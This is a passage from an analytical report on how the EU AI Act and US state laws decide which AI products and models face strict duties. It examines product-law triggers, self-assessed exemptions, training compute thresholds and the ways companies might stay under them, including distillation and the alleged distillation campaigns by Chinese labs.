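Under the amendment, a product can therefore be high-risk without needing a third-party assessment, though the trigger seemed to require both. The toy robot is high-risk, and its manufacturer has all the duties that come with that tier. But the manufacturer can do its own assessment if it applies both the toy standards and harmonised standards for the AI Act's requirements. The AI Act standards were still unfinished when Jacobs and colleagues wrote. Until they exist, or the Commission adopts common specifications in their place, a manufacturer under Section A can't use the self-assessment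 option for a product with high-risk AI.

The Act also changes what an outside check includes. Many procedures in the product laws, such as module B followed by C, examine the product but not the organisation behind it. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for AI, because an assessor can tell little from a single inspection of a system that keeps learning or whose reasoning nobody can follow. The assessor also needs to know how the company notices and handles unexpected behaviour. The Commission's original proposal added an audit of the quality management system but dropped the rules on examining the AI's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some providers could then pass without anyone testing the AI itself. The final text requires both the audit and the examination of the documentation.

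The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things such as user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the gas appliance in the Commission's example should still count. The general definition still mentions danger to property, but Article 6(1b) does not. This difference may matter in court, because an efficiency system whose failure could only destroy an empty building may now be outside the tier.

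Machinery moved from Section A to Section B, so manufacturers will follow AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation instead of following the AI Act directly. The Commission must write these requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 6(1) will still determine which machinery AI they cover. Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, and that technical standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. But the amendment also postponed the AI Act's own duties for products to the same date, which weakens the first objection. Machinery will fall behind other products only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements than the Act's.

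The duties for high-risk products were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. Those for the sensitive uses in Annex III were due on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment's preamble attributes the change to delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities.

### Wording the intended purpose

None of these duties apply yet, so there can be no record of companies breaking them. Older evidence comes from medical software, where a company's description of its product has long determined which rules the company faces.

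In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands. Whoop had marketed its blood pressure estimation feature as a wellness tool. The FDA considered the feature a medical device that needed authorisation, because estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Whoop disagreed. The case shows that a regulator may reject a company's label for its product, but it doesn't prove that Whoop chose the label to avoid the rules.

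The same choice of words would affect an app's status under two EU laws. If the app's stated purpose is not medical, the Medical Devices Regulation doesn't apply, so the app can't be high-risk under that part of Annex I to the AI Act. In terms of the previous section's model of US listed companies, the AI Act increases *k*, the annual cost of being above the line, so more companies benefit from avoidance.

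According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft, a provider can't exclude high-risk uses from a system's intended purpose just by forbidding them in the terms of service. It must describe the purpose consistently in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If it advertises the system as suitable for almost anything, authorities may conclude that the intended purpose includes foreseeable high-risk uses.

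For products, the failure test is a stronger safeguard than any of this. Even if a lift company calls its door system an efficiency tool in every document it publishes, the system is still a safety component because the doors can hurt people if it fails.

A clear exclusion still benefits the original provider in one way. A customer who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the duties. The original company normally has to help by supplying documentation and technical access. Under the amended Article 25, it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. A company could sell a general tool with that exclusion, expect some customers to ignore it, and leave them with duties they may be unable to fulfil.

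### Disputing the safety component or the device class

A manufacturer can also argue about what would happen if its AI failed. The European Commission says in its draft that failure must be more than a theoretical possibility, which leaves room for disagreement about what is likely. Most of the evidence would be the manufacturer's own analysis of how the product can fail. An authority could examine that analysis, but only if it had a reason to look at the product.

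A company might also take its AI out of the high-risk tier by changing the product's design, which would not be gaming if the change also reduced the danger. For example, if a lift company adds a simple mechanical sensor that always stops the doors, a fault in the AI may no longer endanger anyone.

Ståhl and Romani worry that a narrower definition could one day exclude AI-supported braking. Under the current definition, an argument for excluding it should fail, because an emergency brake is meant to prevent injury. The harder cases are probably systems that assist a human operator, because the manufacturer can say that the operator would have noticed the problem.

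Makers of medical software can try to avoid the trigger by seeking a lower device class. An ordinary Class I device doesn't need a notified body, whereas one in Class IIa or above generally does. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions belongs in Class IIa or above. A company that wants to stay in Class I therefore has a reason to say that its app only stores or transmits information.

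This has already led to a court case in Germany. In 2024 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled that a dermatology app marketed as a Class I device belonged in Class IIa or higher. Patients used the app to send a skin specialist pictures and answers to questions. A competitor had brought the case.

The ruling shows that software can reach the EU market in too low a class, and that rivals have a reason to look for such cases. It can't show how often software is misclassified this way, or whether the company was trying to avoid the rules or had misunderstood them. A bunching study would not help much, because a large number of apps in Class I could just mean that many apps are harmless.

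### The self-assessed exemption in Article 6(3)

Annex III classifies AI systems by use, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Providers assess most of these systems themselves, without a notified body, and Article 6(3) also lets them decide that a listed system isn't high-risk.

To use the exemption, a provider must conclude that the system poses no significant risk of harm, and that at least one of four conditions applies. The system may:

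- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- do preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics.

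Whether hiring software counts as high-risk can depend on how its function is described. According to Freshfields' summary, the draft guidelines would exempt AI that writes a job advertisement from a recruiter's instructions, but not AI that ranks applicants or labels them as more or less useful, because this influences the hiring decision. A vendor with a ranking tool might say that it only "organises" applications. It might also split the tool into one part that extracts data and another that sorts it, and claim the exemption for each. Splitting the tool would not work under the draft, because authorities should assess connected systems by their combined effect. Having a person approve the result would not exempt the tool either, because human oversight is already a duty for high-risk systems.

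Misclassified systems are hard to detect because nobody has to approve a provider's assessment in advance. The provider must document the assessment before sale, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a national authority on request. If authorities notice a system that a provider misclassified to escape the duties, Article 80 of the Act allows them to fine the provider.

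The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, kept the duty to register but deleted two items from the registration form. One was the provider's short summary of why the system isn't high-risk. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but a journalist or a rejected job applicant will have less information.

These rules start in December 2027, so the register can't yet show how many providers use the exemption. The closest precedent is the New York rule described earlier, under which few companies filed anything. The EU register should reveal more, because companies that claim the exemption have to say so there. But a company that never registers would be as hard to find as in New York.

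The Commission can add, change or remove the four conditions without a new law if there is concrete evidence for doing so. A register with thousands of entries for "preparatory" hiring tools might provide that evidence.

### Selling one unit early

Companies can also avoid the duties by putting a high-risk system on the market before the rules start. Such a system doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, this protection covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without any new duties or certificates.

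A manufacturer could therefore rush a product to market by 1 August 2028 and sell it for years. This would be more useful for a lift controller or a laboratory instrument whose design stays the same for a decade than for software that changes every few months, since a significant change ends the protection. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### The case for an inherited trigger

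In 2020, before it had drafted the AI Act, the European Commission was worried that products containing AI would be assessed twice. Without a link to product law, a company that makes an AI-controlled medical scanner might need one certificate for the scanner and another for the AI, each from a different body. Under the Act, the company follows the product procedure it already knows, and the assessor adds the AI requirements to it. The July 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that overlapping AI duties can be reduced.

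The link also makes use of existing expertise. Whether a fault in a scanner's AI is dangerous depends on what the scanner does to a patient, and a body that has assessed scanners for years is well placed to judge that. Jacobs and colleagues, who criticise most other parts of the arrangement, find that the competence rules for these bodies are generally suitable for AI. But experience with scanners does not guarantee expertise in machine learning. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws can assess AI for now if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028 and specify which types of AI they want to assess.

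As a trigger, the procedure has some practical advantages over a numerical threshold. A manufacturer can usually tell at the design stage whether the procedure will apply, and more efficient training methods don't change the answer. Some products, such as passenger lifts, are also hard to pass off as something else.

The trigger seems to work best for products like lifts, where the worst accident is much the same with or without AI and lawmakers accounted for it long ago. It works worst where AI makes a low-risk product dangerous, or where the product's risk class depends on what the manufacturer says it is for.

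Cabral argues in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* that the Act's lists neither protect people's rights nor give companies legal certainty, and would prefer a general test of risk. Such a test could cover the frail residents' thermostat. But if providers applied the test themselves, it would have the same weakness as Article 6(3), because they would be judging their own products and few people would check.

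A narrower fix would keep the link to product law and add a fallback to Article 6(1). An AI safety component would be high-risk whenever the sectoral law puts the product in a dangerous class, even if that law waives the outside check. This would cover the custom-made medical devices. For products in low-risk classes, lawmakers could copy the machinery rule into the other sectoral laws and drop its requirement that the system be self-evolving, so that it also covers frozen systems.

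## Training compute as a trigger and how well it tracks capability

The Article 6(1) trigger depends on choices that lawmakers made about products, often long before anyone put AI in them. For general-purpose models, lawmakers in the EU, California and New York instead chose training compute, which the developer can calculate. Researchers in 2024 had good reasons to prefer this measure to the alternatives, but some of those reasons are weaker for the models of 2026.

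### Estimating training compute

A language model contains *parameters*, numerical values that training adjusts. It learns from text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For most such models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the arithmetic per parameter for one token. To make a prediction, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, so four more operations.

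A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU line. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10^25, just over. The developer picks the parameter and token counts before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the model should exceed the EU line.

Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. The formula should include only the active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion in the formula would give a figure ten times as high and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

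A cloud company or an inspector may not know the number of parameters or tokens, but may know how many chips ran and for how long. They can then estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the hours, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it actually reached. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 running at top speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40 per cent of top speed is a reasonable figure for a large training run. At that rate the 9 × 10^24 model needs about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 A100s for twelve weeks. But if the chips reached 45 per cent, the same chip-hours amount to 1.01 × 10^25. An outsider using this method can tell that a model is close to the 10^25 threshold, but not whether it is above it.

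Neither method specifies what counts as training, and Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and leave out test runs and later training. That gives companies some room to choose which compute they count.

### The lines in EU and US law

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the company can try to rebut this when it notifies the Commission. If its arguments don't persuade the Commission, the model stays in the strict tier. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes compute used for anything the developer does to improve the model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating synthetic training data.

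California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law covers a company once it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute. Unlike the EU's rules, it gives the company no opportunity to show that a model above the threshold is harmless. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly, legislators responded to opposition by, among other changes, excluding models below the threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to make certain adjustments by regulation. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's threshold without a new law.

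New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, 10^26. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also required that the compute cost more than $100 million, but amendments agreed when the governor signed it brought the law closer to California's.

The American figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies had to tell the federal government when they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected it from theft, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then it had inspired the high thresholds in US bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The two states therefore use a number that predates the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

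The EU's training compute threshold is one-tenth of California's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is in the strict tier in the EU but isn't a "frontier model" in California.

### The case for compute in 2024

Heim and Koessler made the first full argument for using compute as a trigger. It relies on *scaling laws*, patterns researchers had found in how models improve with size. More compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. One reason is misuse, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can also help attackers. The other is that people use capable models more widely and depend on them more, so any failure has larger consequences.

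Training compute was also chosen as a trigger for practical reasons. It is known early and easy to calculate, and a cloud provider could confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford that much compute.

Under one proposal, regulators would use a training compute threshold to choose which models to examine, then decide what safeguards each model needs from capability tests rather than from compute alone. Precautions could also start at the threshold, as long as the company can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

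Even when the scaling laws hold, training compute is a guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to when a specific dangerous ability will appear. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but particular abilities appear less smoothly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored almost nothing on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Regulators would still have to worry about sudden jumps in risk, because a cyberattack does harm only if it works.

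Heim and Koessler were also replying to Sara Hooker, who had warned in 2024 that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. They agreed that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and risk, but thought this might happen gradually. No one could settle the disagreement at the time, because it depended on how fast algorithms would improve.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

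According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's article of 4 December 2026 discloses that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations. The article also predicts that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it doesn't limit the pace of its own research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. On this view, a company's total compute still matters a great deal, but the amount that goes into any one model matters less.

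Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure in a post that day, which IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) summarises. McCandlish wrote that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own could miss capable models. In McCandlish's view, the threshold had already left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors, and McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would have a downside for Anthropic.

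The account gives no compute figure for any model and doesn't name the ones below the threshold, which are the details a regulator would need most. Its claim about "most" of a year's releases is less informative than its claim about frontier models, because those releases can include small, cheap models that nobody expected to exceed 10^26. In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that the earlier Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took less. If he is right, the California threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses the ones just behind them.

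The claim also covers only models that Anthropic has released. 机器之心 reports that the company had three stronger or comparable models in internal use between August and November. The newest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

backslashN reports McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. That rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had left out a large part of the training compute. It is less clear whether the figure includes compute used by a bigger model to write training data for a smaller one, which matters for distillation.

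The disclosure does less damage to the EU's line. A model can take "considerably less" than 10^26 operations and still be well above 10^25.

It also shows that a compute figure can be externally checkable without having been checked. Nesov had used chip numbers and prices to estimate 3 × 10^26 for the first training of the Opus 4 models, three times the California threshold, and lowered the estimate after the disclosure. A cloud provider might have got much closer using its usage records, which the public doesn't have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a partial remedy. The company has begun to report how it divides its compute, and it plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access that its own risk assessment teams have.

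### How fast a fixed line loses meaning

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers agree that it has risen quickly, but their estimates of the rate differ widely.

Older research that Pistillo and colleagues cite found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many different tests on a single scale, estimates that the yearly multiplier is about six.

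In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a publicly available model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year. The larger gain came from choosing and cleaning text, which adds little to a count of training operations.

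If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a capability that once took *C* operations takes *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. The table applies this to a capability that needed exactly 10^26 operations in late 2023, when the US order introduced that figure.

| Source of the estimate | Gain per year | Operations needed three years later | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
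| Research cited by Pistillo and colleagues | 2.5 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

On the middle estimate, by late 2026 developers could match a model that only just reached the American threshold in 2023 while staying under even the EU's threshold. On the slowest estimate, matching it would still take more compute than the EU's threshold, but less than a sixth of the American one.

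The slowest estimate is probably too low for frontier models. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU threshold, and many improvements help big runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a new design might be equivalent to using 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times the compute in a run of 10^25. Developers can tune newer models to benchmarks, which may inflate estimates based on benchmark scores, so the sixfold figure might be too high. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that a fixed compute threshold could correspond to the same level of capability for a decade.

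Falling costs alone wouldn't take the newest models below the threshold, because developers can spend the savings on larger training runs. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that used 10^25 operations in late 2023 would use more than 6 × 10^26 three years later, and only models that matched older capabilities with less compute would fall below the American threshold. Anthropic's disclosure is surprising because some frontier models were also below it.

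Nesov offers a partial defence of compute limits. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods developed since then triple efficiency, matching it would still take 10^26. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next big training run, planned for January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27. The largest models may therefore stay above the limit for some time, but one more tripling of efficiency would let a competitor match Fable 5 with about 3 × 10^25.

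### Reinforcement learning and inference

Efficiency gains weaken the link between compute and loss, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success, weakens the link between loss and capability.

机器之心 gives figures for several OpenAI models, with loss measured on OpenAI's own code. GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, 0.904, but o1 had far more reinforcement learning and scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, against 127 for GPT-4o. The later o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A regulator who ranked these models by how well they predict text would put GPT-4.5 first, ahead of o1 and o3, which are more capable.

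Progress in general capability sped up at about the time companies turned to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The timing is consistent with reinforcement learning being the cause but doesn't prove it.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. 机器之心 notes that improvement in capability scores did not speed up as much. So a given improvement in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed improvement in capability.

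The EU and California also count the compute used for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler had advised against counting anything after pretraining. Later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of, so they thought measuring it wasn't worth the trouble. That advice is now outdated. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the first example generates 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and learns from all of them. Generating each token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes another 6, which adds 8 × 10^24 operations. The total rises from 9 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25, so training that Heim and Koessler would have left out takes the model over the EU threshold.

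Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning corrects the total, but the total still doesn't reliably track capability. An operation used for reinforcement learning on difficult coding tasks may add much more capability than one used to train on more web pages, so two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do.

Training thresholds have never included *inference*, the computation a model performs when somebody uses it. Our 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it needs about a hundred times as many, and it may solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong. The training total is the same in both cases. Pistillo and colleagues point out that inference across all users can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Neither law counts customers'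 inference, so a buyer with a large budget can get more out of a model than its tier implies. This coverage gap was much smaller before reasoning models existed.

### Drift or gaming

The public evidence suggests that the models below the American threshold of 10^26 operations are there because of drift rather than gaming. Developers would pursue efficient training even without a compute threshold, because it saves money and lets them build a better model with the chips they have. Anthropic's models also became more capable while staying below 10^26, which gaming alone would not explain.

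McCandlish says that many models took considerably less than 10^26 operations to train, which also suggests that companies did not plan those runs around the law. A company that did would have reason to stop just short of the limit, like the French employers who declare 49 employees. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

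This evidence covers only one company and comes from the company itself. A public call for stricter rules doesn't show how engineers chose the size of a particular run. Other developers have not published comparable figures, and the incentive to trim a run may be stronger near the EU's threshold, where a few per cent more compute brings several new duties. A regulator could check planning documents for signs of this. If a planned run shrank from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP after lawyers reviewed it, the developer would struggle to attribute the cut to better algorithms.

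## Ways to stay under a compute threshold

A developer can get under a compute threshold without shrinking its training run. It could leave some compute out of the count, start from another company's model, copy abilities from a stronger model, run a weaker model for longer on each task, or not report the run. Companies already do several of these things to save money. As far as is publicly known, nobody has caught an AI developer doing any of them to avoid a compute rule.

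### What goes into the EU count

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used in training. The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which don't bind the courts but show how the Commission will enforce the Act. The main cases are these:

| Compute used for | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
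| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training the larger model in a distillation | No |
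| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

A developer can get under a compute threshold by not counting the synthetic data it generated and then discarded. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 20 trillion tokens of training data, and the developer keeps the best tenth. At 2 operations per parameter per token, generating all of it takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the rest of the training takes 8 × 10^24, the correct total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A developer that counts only the samples it kept would get 8.4 × 10^24, which is below it. This would be pure gaming, because the trained model is the same either way. California's list of what to count mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so a developer there would have a better argument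 for leaving it out.

A developer can usually leave a failed run's compute out of the total legitimately, because only what the staff learned carries over. But if the developer restarts from a version of the model saved during that run, the run's compute counts. Neither law allows a developer to leave out compute used for reinforcement learning.

The Commission also accepts an estimate that the developer honestly believes to be accurate within 30 per cent of the stated figure. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 might therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The developer has to document its assumptions, so a habit of choosing the lowest plausible figure would show up in the documents, but someone would have to request them to notice it.

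### Splitting the training

Neither the EU nor California lets a developer count pretraining and reinforcement learning as two models of 7 × 10^24 FLOP each. In the EU, a model starts with its large pretraining run, and everything the developer does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, points out that this includes fine-tuning for a specialised use after release. Compute is also added together when models are merged, so if a developer trains two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and merges their parameters, the result counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

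Spreading the work over several companies doesn't help much either. If one company builds a model for another, the provider is the company that puts the model on the market under its own name. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. Corporate restructuring is a bigger problem for revenue thresholds than for compute thresholds.

A developer outside the EU can pass the duties on to a customer. If the developer clearly forbids any use of its model in the EU, but a customer builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the European Commission regards the customer as the provider. The compute total stays the same, but the duties fall on a company that may know little about how the model was trained.

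The guidelines don't make clear how to count separate models that work together by reading each other's answers. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which researchers combined six openly available models this way and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answer quality. The rule on merging covers shared parameters, and these models share none, so each would presumably count on its own. The experiment shows that combining models can improve ordinary answers, but not that six weak models could plan a cyberattack that none of them could plan alone.

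### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies adapt models that other companies trained. If every adaptation counted as a new model, a small firm that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own manuals could take on the duties of a frontier developer. The European Commission therefore treats whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

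Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. That took 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is in the systemic-risk tier. A modifier would need to train it on about 16.7 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02 per cent of the original compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently come near the threshold and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

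If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original's compute, its limit is fixed at a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for an original in the systemic-risk tier, and a third of 10^23 for any other. In the example, not knowing would lower the modifier's limit from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24, so it would gain nothing by pretending not to know.

The rule works less well for original models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24 of its own. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is only 31 per cent of the original, so the company would normally not become a provider and nobody would have to report the new total. If it added 3 × 10^24, or 37.5 per cent, it would become the provider and have to count the original training too, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The same gap exists for any original model above 7.5 × 10^24.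 If three unrelated companies modified a model in turn, each adding 30 per cent to what it received, the total would more than double, and the guidelines don't say how to treat such a chain.

The original developer can't use this gap itself, because the one-third rule applies only to other companies that are not acting on its behalf. A bigger worry is that some dangerous changes need little compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can remove the safety controls inside a model. A modifier could do that while staying far below the one-third threshold, so the rule would not cover the change.

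### Distilling from a larger model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model and gains some of the teacher's ability with much less compute. The EU's count of the student's training compute excludes the teacher's training but includes the compute used to generate the student's training data, if that data is kept private.

Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens to train a student model with 50 billion. Training the student takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the data takes 2 × (500 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 10^25 FLOP, so the total is 1.3 × 10^25, which puts the student above the threshold. If the teacher generated only 1 trillion tokens and the other 9 trillion came from the web, the total would be 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

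A developer could also stay under the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, at least on a literal reading of the Commission's exemption. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. That reason applies to a developer that finds the data online, but the wording also seems to cover the developer that generated the data. Its student model would then count as 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but every competitor would have access to the training data.

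Harned describes another version, in which a company trains a teacher above 10^25, never offers it in the EU, and sells only the student there. Harned points out that this might fail because the AI Act also places a model in the systemic-risk tier, whatever its compute, if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the duties apply from the moment the model has those capabilities. But so far only compute triggers the duty to notify, so the developer of a very capable student could have all the duties of the tier without having to tell anyone that the model exists. California's definition has no capability test.

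The teacher might itself be subject to the Act. The guidelines treat a model as on the EU market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product it provides to others. It is unclear whether using the teacher to write that product's training data would count as such a process.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

AI companies commonly use distillation internally, with their own models as teachers. The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. The White House made a similar accusation in April.

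The most detailed public allegations of distillation are in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and call this the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", which made the requests hard to trace. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

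The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 weren't released until August and September 2025, months after R1. This discrepancy makes the list of sources less reliable, but it doesn't refute the broader allegation.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, had not read the US reports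 but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. Neither ministry denied that Chinese companies distil. The claims about the scale of distillation, the use of fraudulent access and how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models remain allegations.

Even if the allegations are all true, they are not evidence that anyone was avoiding a compute rule. The agencies say the companies wanted to save compute, research costs and time, and a company short of chips has those reasons whether or not a threshold exists. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, but that complaint concerns a price, not a compute figure given to a regulator. Copying of this kind may break contracts, but it causes a compute threshold to drift by lowering the compute that a given ability requires.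 Better evidence of gaming would be a company with plenty of chips that distilled its own large model only to keep the version it sells below 10^25.

A developer could count the compute used to generate copied data and still stay far below the threshold, because it would add little to the total. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported produced 2,000 tokens, and the teacher model had 500 billion active parameters, generating all the answers took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the EU threshold.

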